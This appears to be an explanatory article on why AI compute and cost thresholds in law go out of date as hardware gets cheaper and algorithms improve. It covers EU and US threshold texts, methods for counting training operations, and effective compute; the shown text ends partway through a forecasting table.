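# Defining AI capability and compute thresholds that hold as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve

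## Why thresholds for AI go out of date

An AI threshold is a stated level of computation, developer spending or model capability at which a consequence follows. Laws, company safety policies, treaty proposals and forecasts all set such thresholds, in terms like "10^25 operations of training", "$100 million of compute" or "can replace a research team". Thresholds set in operations or dollars go out of date because computation gets cheaper and training methods improve every year. A threshold that picked out the most powerful systems when it was drafted will pick out a different set a few years later, even if its wording stays the same.

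### What a threshold does

In law, crossing a threshold usually creates a duty. The EU's AI Act, for example, obliges the developer of a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train to notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a licensing scheme based on aircraft certification, in which a developer must get a regulator's authorization before starting a training run above some large amount of computation. A treaty might go further, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, analyses a regime in which states ban training above a set amount of computation. Within a company, a threshold more often triggers a safeguard, such as a round of tests for dangerous abilities or tighter security around the model's files. In a forecast, a threshold lets people check whether the prediction was right. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025)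 gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, which can be compared with a good list of models.

Drafters set thresholds in operations or dollars because nobody can yet tell how much harm a planned model could do. They hope that these quantities rise and fall with the harm. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that an ideal agreement might be based on international approval of a detailed argument that a system is safe. They think the field understands safety too poorly for that, so they work with limits on the size of training runs.

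*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article on rules that rest on proxies, borrows an example from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer: "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", although some people drive safely above 55 and others dangerously below it. The limit is therefore both overinclusive, because it reaches some harmless conduct, and underinclusive, because it misses some harmful conduct. Most proxies have both faults to some degree, and drafters accept some error for the sake of a rule that people can follow. But the error can grow. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law to collect royalties on digital music-recording equipment, wrote it with digital tape recorders in mind, and left computer hard drives outside its definitions. The mp3 player, which copied music from hard drives, made the statute obsolete less than six years after it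 passed.

Training computation is an indirect measure of a model's risk. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain that more computation tends to lower a model's loss (the error in its predictions), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. None of these links holds perfectly, and they call computation a very crude proxy for risk. They still favour it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A developer can work out the computation before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for capability, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing inside the model.

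Compute thresholds also tend to go out of date more slowly than the royalty law did, and at rates that one can estimate. One can therefore calculate how far out of date a given threshold will be.

### Operations, prices and algorithms

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP, short for "floating-point operations". People easily confuse this total with the speed of the hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would keep about a thousand of these chips busy for a year.

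Price-performance is the number of operations that a given sum of money buys. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute that a given capability requires, thanks to better algorithms or data. Effort is the computation, money or skilled human time needed to reach a result, and a statement of effort is incomplete without the conditions it assumes. For example, 10^25 operations achieve much more with this year's methods than with those of five years ago, and $100 million buys a different amount of computation at each year's prices. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) therefore recommends that governments regularly update both their thresholds and the accounting standards behind them.

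In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model the performance a developer gets from an investment as p = f_a(f_h(i)). Here i is the sum invested, f_h converts dollars into operations (price-performance), and f_a converts operations into performance p (algorithmic efficiency). Performance means a directly measurable quantity, such as loss. They use "capability" for what a model can do in the world, which may jump even when performance improves gradually. Both functions rise over time. The model doesn't specify how fast, but assuming a constant rate for each keeps the remaining calculation short.

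Suppose that a capability takes F operations today and that these cost K, so that one operation costs K/F. Let better algorithms divide the operations needed by a factor a each year, and let a dollar buy h times more operations each year. After t years:

- the capability needs F / a^t operations;
- one operation costs (K/F) / h^t;
- the capability costs the product of the two, K / (a·h)^t.

This example uses a = 3 and h = 1.3 only for illustration. Barnett's estimates for a range from 3 to 60, so 3 is the lowest. Heim and Koessler quote a doubling every 2.1 to 2.5 years for graphics chips, which implies an h slightly more than 1.3. The example starts with a system that takes 10^25 operations and costs $100 million.

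| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Cost of the same capability | Operations that $100 million buys | Cost of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $26 million | 1.3 × 10^25 | $77 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $6.6 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | $59 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $1.7 million | 2.2 × 10^25 | $46 million |

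Costs have fallen about this fast in at least two cases. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The first case is a narrow image task and the second is a company's claim about its own product, so they show only that a combined factor of 3.9 is plausible.

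### What a fixed line catches after three years

If thresholds are fixed at 10^25 operations and $100 million, the system in the table is exactly at both in year zero. By year three, someone can build an equally capable system with a twenty-seventh of the operations and about a sixtieth of the money, which puts it far below both thresholds.

Stronger systems also fall below the thresholds over time. In year three, a run just under 10^25 operations achieves what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 operations at the start. A run just under $100 million achieves what would have taken 5.9 × 10^26 operations, because cheaper hardware, as well as better algorithms, increases what a fixed budget can achieve. A developer can also exceed one threshold but not the other. A $60 million run in year three uses 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the compute threshold but below the dollar threshold.

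Meanwhile, the threshold also reaches smaller budgets, because training a model that crosses it costs $46 million by year three, down from $100 million. Based on these two changes, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* concludes that a compute threshold is likely to become both underinclusive and overinclusive soon after it takes effect. The arithmetic supports the claim that it becomes underinclusive, but the claim that it becomes overinclusive is more doubtful. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations in year three is more capable than one trained with the same amount of compute in year zero, so a rule aimed purely at capability has no more reason to exempt it than before. The rule becomes overinclusive only if its drafters also meant to spare smaller firms, or if society has become better at coping with models that capable, which Heim and Koessler think possible.

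With a = 3, a regulator would have to halve a threshold about every seven and a half months to keep it matched to one capability. Even with a safety margin, a threshold that starts ten times below the operations a dangerous capability requires will stop catching that capability after 2.1 years, or after less than seven months if a is 60, the top of Barnett's range. Barnett also warns that as a treaty's threshold falls, the relevant training runs start to fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through computation would probably be infeasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the steady fall in the computation required the most widely discussed structural threat to this approach.

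### More developers, and higher peaks

As costs fall, a given level of performance takes less investment, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given investment buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. They took the pair from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which described the same effects for methods that learn from less data. In the arithmetic above, both effects come from the factor (a·h)^t, which is 59 after three years. The original system then costs 1/59 as much, and a developer who still spends $100 million gets what $5.9 billion would have bought at the start.

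Their illustration has three groups with fixed budgets, all waiting for the same "Capability X": a large investor at the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. They give no figures, but if X would cost $1 billion at the start, then at the rates used here a developer with $100 million reaches it after 1.7 years, one with $10 million after 3.4 years, and a group with $100,000 after 6.8 years. Each tenfold reduction in budget adds 1.7 years. By the time the $10 million developer reaches X, the $100 million developer can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the smaller developer is still behind.

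In this model, dangerous capabilities, like useful ones, appear first at the developers that spend the most and then spread to others. The delay before they spread is the time available to prepare defences, so Pilz and colleagues argue for watching the largest developers closely, "at least for a time".

The real intervals could be longer or shorter. AI companies' spending rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the leading developers, who also keep their algorithms secret and design their own chips. All of this lengthens their lead. Followers do catch up on tasks that have a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending improved them very little after that. The largest exception is people who never train a model and so are not restricted by a threshold on training. When a developer publishes a model's weights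 (the numerical values that training produced), everyone with the hardware to run the model has its capability that day, and so does anyone with that hardware who steals the weights.

Heim and Koessler stress that cheaper hardware and better algorithms also affect a threshold set in operations differently. Cheaper hardware lets more developers cross the threshold but does not change what a model trained with 10^25 operations can do, so a regulator who raises the threshold to spare the newcomers accepts more risk. Algorithmic progress does change what such a model can do. In their account, it can also change how many developers are in scope, though only indirectly, since a better algorithm doesn't change the price of an operation. Perhaps it makes large training runs worth paying for to more firms. More clearly, it lets more developers reach a given capability while staying well below the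 threshold.

### What a threshold could hold constant

Anyone who revises a threshold has to decide what should stay the same as the numbers change, and the choice makes a large difference. The earlier example of a threshold that starts at 10^25 operations illustrates this.

A compute threshold meant to catch every system at or above some capability level has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. After three years at the illustrative rates, it would be 3.7 × 10^23 operations, which anyone with $1.7 million could afford.

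To keep the burden on a certain set of developers, such as those who can spend $100 million on a training run, the compute threshold has to rise with price-performance, to 2.2 × 10^25 operations. Much of the appeal of raising it is that governments would have fewer models to supervise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow by more each year than the year before, and warns that this will strain the governments that must supervise them.

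A threshold could also follow the frontier, defined here as the largest training run to date. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that would automatically stay a factor of ten below that run. The argument for following the frontier is that the least familiar and least predictable capabilities appear there first. By their figures, training runs have grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If that pace held, a threshold that started at 10^25 operations would reach 6.4 × 10^26 after three years. That would be about 1,700 times the computation then needed to match a system trained with 10^25 operations at the start.

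## A fixed count of operations, revised by a regulator

Lawmakers have mostly put off deciding what a threshold should hold constant. In the European Union, the US federal government and two US states, they wrote a fixed number of operations into a legal text and left someone to change it later. This approach can work even if the number soon goes out of date, as long as operations are a sensible measure and someone does revise the number. The argument for counting operations is fairly strong, but there has been very little revision so far.

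### The case for a raw count

Heim and Koessler base much of their case on the fact that a developer knows the count before training. A run on tens of thousands of chips needs a budget, and the model's design and the amount of data determine the total number of operations. Knowing the count early matters because some duties, such as protecting a model's weights from theft during the run, only make sense before or during training. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the research institute MIRI, adds that testing a finished model might come too late, since a dangerous system may be impossible to contain once it exists.

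A raw count is also hard to evade. With a given training method, less computation produces a weaker model, so a developer who uses less to stay under the threshold also reduces the risk. A benchmark (a standard test of ability) is easier to evade, because a developer can make a model do badly on the test while keeping the ability. Heim and Koessler treat better algorithms as ordinary progress, not evasion. That is fair to developers, but a regulator looking for dangerous models will still miss any that better algorithms keep under the threshold.

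Heim and Koessler argue that the duties triggered by the count should be light and reversible, because the count is only a crude first filter. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator, secure the model and test it for dangerous capabilities. The lasting safeguards would depend on the results, and the developer could drop any precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to trigger closer assessment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform has to assess systemic risks once it has 45 million monthly users in the Union. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. AI companies broadly accept this approach too. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, says in its *Issue Brief* that it would prefer thresholds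 on capabilities but supports compute as one of several triggers for closer testing.

When a filter like this catches a harmless model, the developer only has to submit a notification and run some tests. Algorithmic progress causes the more serious error, in which the filter misses a dangerous model and the scheme has no later test to catch it.

### Eleven measures compared

Heim and Koessler used their own judgement to rate eleven measures that a regulator might use, and they call the result a first-pass ranking. The table gives six of their seven criteria. The seventh is how closely a measure follows the cost of development, and only training compute gets a clear "high" on it. Parameters are the adjustable values that training sets, and effective compute is a count of operations corrected for better algorithms.

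| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Known before training | Outsiders can verify | How often it needs updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training algorithm | Low | Low | Low to medium | Yes | Medium | Medium |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high | Medium |
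| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | Medium |
| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium | Low to medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | High |
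| Applications | High for some risks, low for others | Medium | Medium | Sometimes | Medium | Low |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Low |
| Actual harm | High | Low | Medium | No | Medium | Low |

Training compute is the only measure that is easy to obtain, hard to evade, open to outside checks and available before training. Loss, capability tests and effective compute are all better indicators of risk. Only one of the seven criteria concerns risk directly, so the comparison favours measures that are practical to administer, which is suitable for a first filter. Someone deciding whether a company may release a finished model would give risk far more weight.

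A few ratings look generous. Capability tests get "medium" for ease of measurement, although Heim and Koessler argue that such tests are very hard to do well. Training compute gets the same "medium" for updating as capability tests, but by the earlier arithmetic, a regulator would have to halve a compute threshold about every seven and a half months to keep it matched to one capability.

### Two ways of counting

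For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two figures:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the model takes about two, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

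Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under half of the 10^26 that American lawmakers have used.

For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, Epoch AI enters only the active parameters in the formula. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct count is 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. Entering all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25, which is above it.

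The other method works from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which allow developers to use either method, give the formula as

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. For the same Llama model, Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours and a utilisation of 38% to 43%. It used Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the result is 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 16% above the first estimate.

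Most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, and at that rate the Llama figure would be 5.5 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum describes a simpler version that multiplies chip-days by peak speed and ignores utilisation. It would put Llama at 1.1 × 10^26, above the American threshold. The Forum suggests this version only for a first estimate and considers the count from the model's design more precise.

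The European Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may therefore have used as many as 1.2 × 10^25. That error matters to a company near the threshold, but it is small compared with how much the meaning of a given count changes as algorithms improve. At threefold a year, the lowest rate used earlier, algorithms improve by 30% in about three months.

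### What belongs in the total

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first run. They argue that the scaling laws linking computation to performance describe pre-training, and that counting fine-tuning would mean repeating the paperwork every time a developer fine-tunes a model. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total computation and, excluding one small robotics model, at most about 14%. They would account for it indirectly by having the regulator base the threshold on what finished products can do, perhaps with a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements in post-training.

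The argument that post-training is small enough to leave out of the count has weakened. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, a 2025 essay from Epoch AI, estimates that the computation spent on "reasoning training", a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length, was growing tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a count that leaves out reasoning training could soon miss most of the total computation.

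EU law already takes the broader view. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes:

- pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the model's parameters;
- generating synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible, with rejected samples included (a developer who generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten counts all 100);
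- the training of any earlier models whose weights the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point.

Developers may leave out:

- tests of the finished model;
- research that only teaches the staff something;
- repeated calculations that merely save memory;
- the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning;
- the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate.

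The Frontier Model Forum agrees about the memory-saving calculations and also excludes computation used on discarded versions of a model. If a developer joins several models and trains them further together, the Forum would add all their computation together. If the models work side by side in a product, it would count each separately.

Counting the computation used to generate synthetic data can raise a model's total substantially. Epoch AI estimates that generating these data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though it calls that an extreme case. Leaving out the computation used to train a teacher model, whose outputs are used to train a student model in distillation, may be a more serious gap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the computation. It was a small model, and the ratio may not hold for current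 ones. If it did, a student of a 10^26-operation teacher would count as 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold.

The European Commission has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. They take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The Commission made the rule relative because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more computation. It admits that few modifications currently reach a third.

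The one-third threshold may be too high for the techniques that now matter most. Epoch AI gives the example of R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to one of its own models. The extra training took about a fifth of the computation used in pre-training, and the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%. A company that made the same change to someone else's model would stay under the threshold.

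### Operations of different precision

Operations also vary in precision. Computers can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and a chip designed for the shorter formats usually performs about twice as many operations per second each time the length halves. Switching a training run from 16 to 8 bits can therefore almost double the number of operations that the same chips perform in the same time, although each operation is less precise.

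The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation as one, whatever its precision. The Forum reasons that capability depends mainly on the number of operations, though it acknowledges that the work behind each one may differ. Equal counting is simple, and any other rule would need an agreed way to convert between numerical formats. However, it lets a developer cross a threshold partly by changing the format, without a matching gain in the model's ability. Precision can also cause errors in the hardware formula. An engineer who measures utilisation against a chip's 8-bit peak but enters its 16-bit peak speed will report about half the true figure.

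The EU defines its threshold in "floating-point operations", but American drafters wrote "integer or floating-point operations". Floating-point numbers have a movable decimal point, while integers are whole numbers. Most training today uses floating-point operations, but Heim and Koessler recommend writing just "operations" in case that changes.

### The counts in law

By October 2026, five operation counts had appeared in the main EU and US texts on general-purpose AI. A delegated act (first row of the table) is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under a power written into the original law.

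| Text | Count | Who may change it | Stated grounds | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | European Commission, by delegated act | Technological developments, such as better algorithms or hardware efficiency | No change known |
| Commission guidelines under the AI Act | 10^23 | European Commission | Technology, markets, experience, court rulings | Raised from a draft figure of 10^22 |
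| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Secretary of Commerce | None listed; updates "as needed on a regular basis" | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | State legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Technology, scientific literature, accepted standards | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | State legislature | None needed | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

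President Biden's order of October 2023 gave the regulator the most discretion. The Secretary of Commerce had to consult four other senior officials but could then redefine the covered models without going back to Congress. Heim and Koessler recommended a review at least every couple of months. They also doubted whether the separate biological threshold made sense, because the evidence for scaling laws in that field is sparse. By July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold of 10^26 operations, and that threshold was unchanged when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if algorithms improved only threefold a year, a training run at the end of the order's fifteen months could match one that would have needed about four times as many operations at the start.

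California's SB 53 gives the regulator a smaller role. The Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model every year and advises the legislature, which has to pass any change itself. The department must keep the definition aimed at models at the frontier, and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler credit operation counts with similar advantages, so the review seems likely to keep some form of compute threshold. The law's count of operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A year between reviews is a long time at the rates used earlier, and the legislature still has to debate the advice after each one.

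New York's RAISE Act also sets the same figure in its definitions. Both states impose their heavier duties only on developers with large revenues.

The lowest number in the table is the only one that a regulator has demonstrably changed. The European Commission uses 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is "general-purpose" and subject to the AI Act's basic duties of documentation. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explains that several of its original reference models came from universities and non-profit groups, and that it decided these were not representative of the models the law should cover. It therefore raised the figure tenfold because it had changed its mind about whom to regulate, not because of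 changes in hardware or algorithms.

The new reference models fit the threshold only loosely. The Commission wanted a count typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. One with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, while one with 600 million is above it because it was trained on far more data. The Commission can easily change the figure because it appears in guidelines that don't bind developers or courts. It can also judge an unusual model by what the model can do.

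### The two grounds in Article 51(3)

The 10^25 threshold has some flexibility. Crossing it creates only a presumption that the model poses systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut by showing that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer carries the burden of proof, and the European Commission won't accept safety measures as a reason to drop the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as its data, parameters and number of users. The Commission could use this power to designate a distilled model, but only after someone has noticed the model.

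Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary, so that it reflects the state of the art in light of technological developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". "Shall" sounds like a duty, but "when necessary" lets the Commission decide when it applies. The Commission's guidelines describe the clause simply as a power.

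Heim and Koessler accept the first reason for revising the threshold but think the second may rest on a misunderstanding, because cheaper hardware brings more developers into scope but does not change the risk from a model at the threshold. The drafters put both reasons in one phrase without saying that they concern different problems.

Their objection is strongest if the threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of risk. But Heim and Koessler read Article 51 as aimed at the most advanced models of the day, and the European Commission has since confirmed that it does not have a fixed level of capability in mind. On that reading, the second ground makes better sense, because cheaper hardware lets the leading developers train with more operations, which raises the count that separates them from everyone else. Better algorithms that every leading developer shares would give less reason to move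 the number, because the largest runs would still tend to produce the most advanced models. The clause lists both causes of change without specifying which way either should move the number, so a Commission official could cite it to justify raising or lowering the threshold.

Heim and Koessler also point out two missing grounds. Researchers may learn more about which models are dangerous, and society may become better or worse at coping with them. The words "such as" allow for other technological developments, but it is hard to count stronger public institutions as a technological development.

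Political pressure in 2025 was mostly to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision combined with a way for developers to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider reform of digital rules, the Digital Omnibus, which it published in November. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal missed the chance to raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025).

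In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included reviewing the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex. According to the same note, the Commission postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which might have reduced reliance on the operation count. By April, the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to cross it in the coming months.

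The EU then adopted the Omnibus in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its opening recitals deal with delayed technical standards, smaller companies, staff training and sexual images made without consent, and don't mention the compute threshold. No delegated act on Article 51 has come to light either, so the 2023 figure of 10^25 appears to stand. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach the duties attached to the threshold up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

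## Computation measured against a fixed year's algorithms

Drafters could change a threshold's unit instead of revising its number, using effective compute, which is the training compute a model would have needed with the algorithms of a stated reference date. Just as economists adjust for inflation by restating a 1990 wage in 2020 dollars to compare it with a 2020 wage, drafters can restate a 2026 model's training compute in operations at 2020 algorithms to compare it with a 2020 model's. At the illustrative rate used earlier, a run of 3.7 × 10^23 operations three years after the reference date would count as 10^25.

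As algorithms improve, it takes less actual computation to reach a threshold set in this unit, so nobody has to revise the number. The threshold doesn't adjust for hardware prices and, like any threshold that holds capability constant, it covers projects with smaller and smaller budgets over time. Its usefulness depends mostly on how well someone can measure the conversion factor.

### Compute-equivalent gain

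The conversion factor is called the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it for two training methods, an older one A and a newer one A'. A method here includes the network's design, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the balance between parameters and data. The gain is a function f(C) such that

A' with C / f(C) operations performs as well as A with C operations.

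If f(10^24) is 8, for example, the newer method needs only 1.25 × 10^23 operations to match what the older one does with 10^24.

Finding a model's effective compute means working in the other direction. Suppose a developer trains a model by method A' with C' operations. Its effective compute E is the number of operations that A would have needed for the same performance, so E / f(E) = C', or

E = C' × f(E).

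Effective compute is therefore the actual compute times the gain, where the gain is measured at the performance the new model reaches. The performance level matters because the gain can vary with it. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM and found a gain of 7.9 at one loss and 29 at a lower loss.

The same definition applies to a single algorithmic improvement. Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how many operations each variant needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the individual gains were less than twofold. Multiplying them predicted a combined 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Multiplying published gains for separate improvements may therefore overstate a conversion factor, in this case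 almost threefold.

Effective compute can also capture improvements that barely change the raw count of operations. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The improved model would count as practically the same as the original under a raw compute threshold, but could count as one trained with up to 20 times the operations under an effective compute threshold.

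### Reading a model off the reference curve

In practice, the measurement goes like this:

1. Choose a measure of performance. The simplest is loss on a fixed body of text that none of the models trained on.
2. Train several models of increasing size with the reference method, and record the operations and the loss for each.
3. Fit a curve to the results, usually of the form L(C) = L₀ + k × C^(−b). L₀ is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes.
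4. Measure the new model's loss on the same text.
5. Find the number of operations at which the reference curve reaches that loss. This is the new model's effective compute, and dividing it by the actual compute gives the gain.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the loss floor of 1.9, which Gundlach and colleagues use. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation with the reference method reduces the loss above the floor by 10%. The developer trained the first three models in the table and extended the curve to get the last three rows.

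| Operations with the reference method | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.000 | 2.900 | Measured |
| 10^22 | 0.900 | 2.800 | Measured |
| 10^23 | 0.810 | 2.710 | Measured |
| 10^24 | 0.729 | 2.629 | Extrapolated |
| 10^25 | 0.656 | 2.556 | Extrapolated |
| 10^26 | 0.590 | 2.490 | Extrapolated |

The developer now uses a better method to train a new model with 10^24 operations and measures a loss of 2.556. The reference method would have needed 10^25 operations to reach that loss, so the model's effective compute is 10^25 operations and the gain is a factor of 10.

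The result is sensitive to small errors in the loss because the curve is so flat. If the true loss were 2.566, the effective compute would be 7.2 × 10^24, and if it were 2.546, it would be 1.4 × 10^25. An error of 0.4% in either direction can therefore put the model well below or well above a threshold of 10^25, and is enough to use up the 30% margin that the European Commission allows for a raw count.

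The extrapolation adds another uncertainty. The reference models tend to be small, because few developers would spend $100 million training a model by an obsolete method just to calibrate a curve. The largest Transformers in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues had 29 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has about 14,000 times as many. Placing a frontier model on such a curve requires assuming that the same formula holds over the whole range.

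The choice of performance measure can matter even more. A developer who adds a lot of code to the training data might produce a model that looks thirty times more efficient on code but only twice as efficient on biology, and both would be correct measurements of its effective compute. Loss on ordinary text is also a poor measure of the effects of fine-tuning, which is meant to change how a model handles tasks, not how well it predicts web text. Each effective-compute figure should therefore be reported with its reference method, reference date and performance measure.

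### Forecasts with a fixed requirement

Forecasters can tolerate more error than regulators, and they have used this measure for longer. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* estimated how many operations it would take to train transformative AI using 2020 algorithms. By transformative AI, she meant AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She then projected spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress separately to estimate when the three together would meet that requirement. A forecaster can therefore revise her projection of chip prices without changing her estimate of the requirement.

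Epoch AI built its Direct Approach model, published in 2023, in much the same way. In each simulated future, transformative AI becomes achievable in the first year t for which

A_t × I_t × F_t > T.

I_t is the money spent on the largest training run, F_t is the number of operations a dollar buys, and A_t is the improvement in algorithms since the reference year. Epoch AI calls the product of I_t and F_t "physical FLOP", and multiplying it by A_t gives "effective FLOP". T is the computation required with 2023 algorithms.

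To estimate T, Epoch AI asked how much text a human judge would need to read before reliably telling a model's work from an expert's. The judge needs more text when the gap in loss between the model and human writing is smaller. Staff members guessed how much text the judge should need before the model counts as good enough, using a typical scientific paper as a guide, and their guesses ranged from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Epoch AI then adjusted for human judges being slower than an ideal judge, by a factor of about 53 in the middle estimate, and used a published scaling law to convert the result into operations. It describes this slowdown factor as perhaps its most subjective input.

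The method gives something close to an upper bound on the computation required, because someone may find an approach that needs less computation than imitating human experts. Epoch AI therefore moved the estimates towards 10^25 operations, reducing their distance from it in orders of magnitude to 5/7 of the original. A sampled requirement of 10^32 operations, for example, would become 10^30.

The other side of the inequality is easier to reproduce. The table uses Epoch AI's middle values and runs from 2023 to 2029, the median year in its results. Spending grows 196% a year, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range. Hardware improves 30% a year, which Epoch AI gives as an example of fast improvement, and the table leaves out gains from specialised chips. For algorithms, the table multiplies Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, by 0.66, the middle guess at the ratio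 of progress in potentially transformative models to progress in computer vision.

| Quantity | 2023 | Growth per year | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $61 million | × 2.96 | $41 billion |
| Operations per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | × 1.3 | 1.9 × 10^18 |
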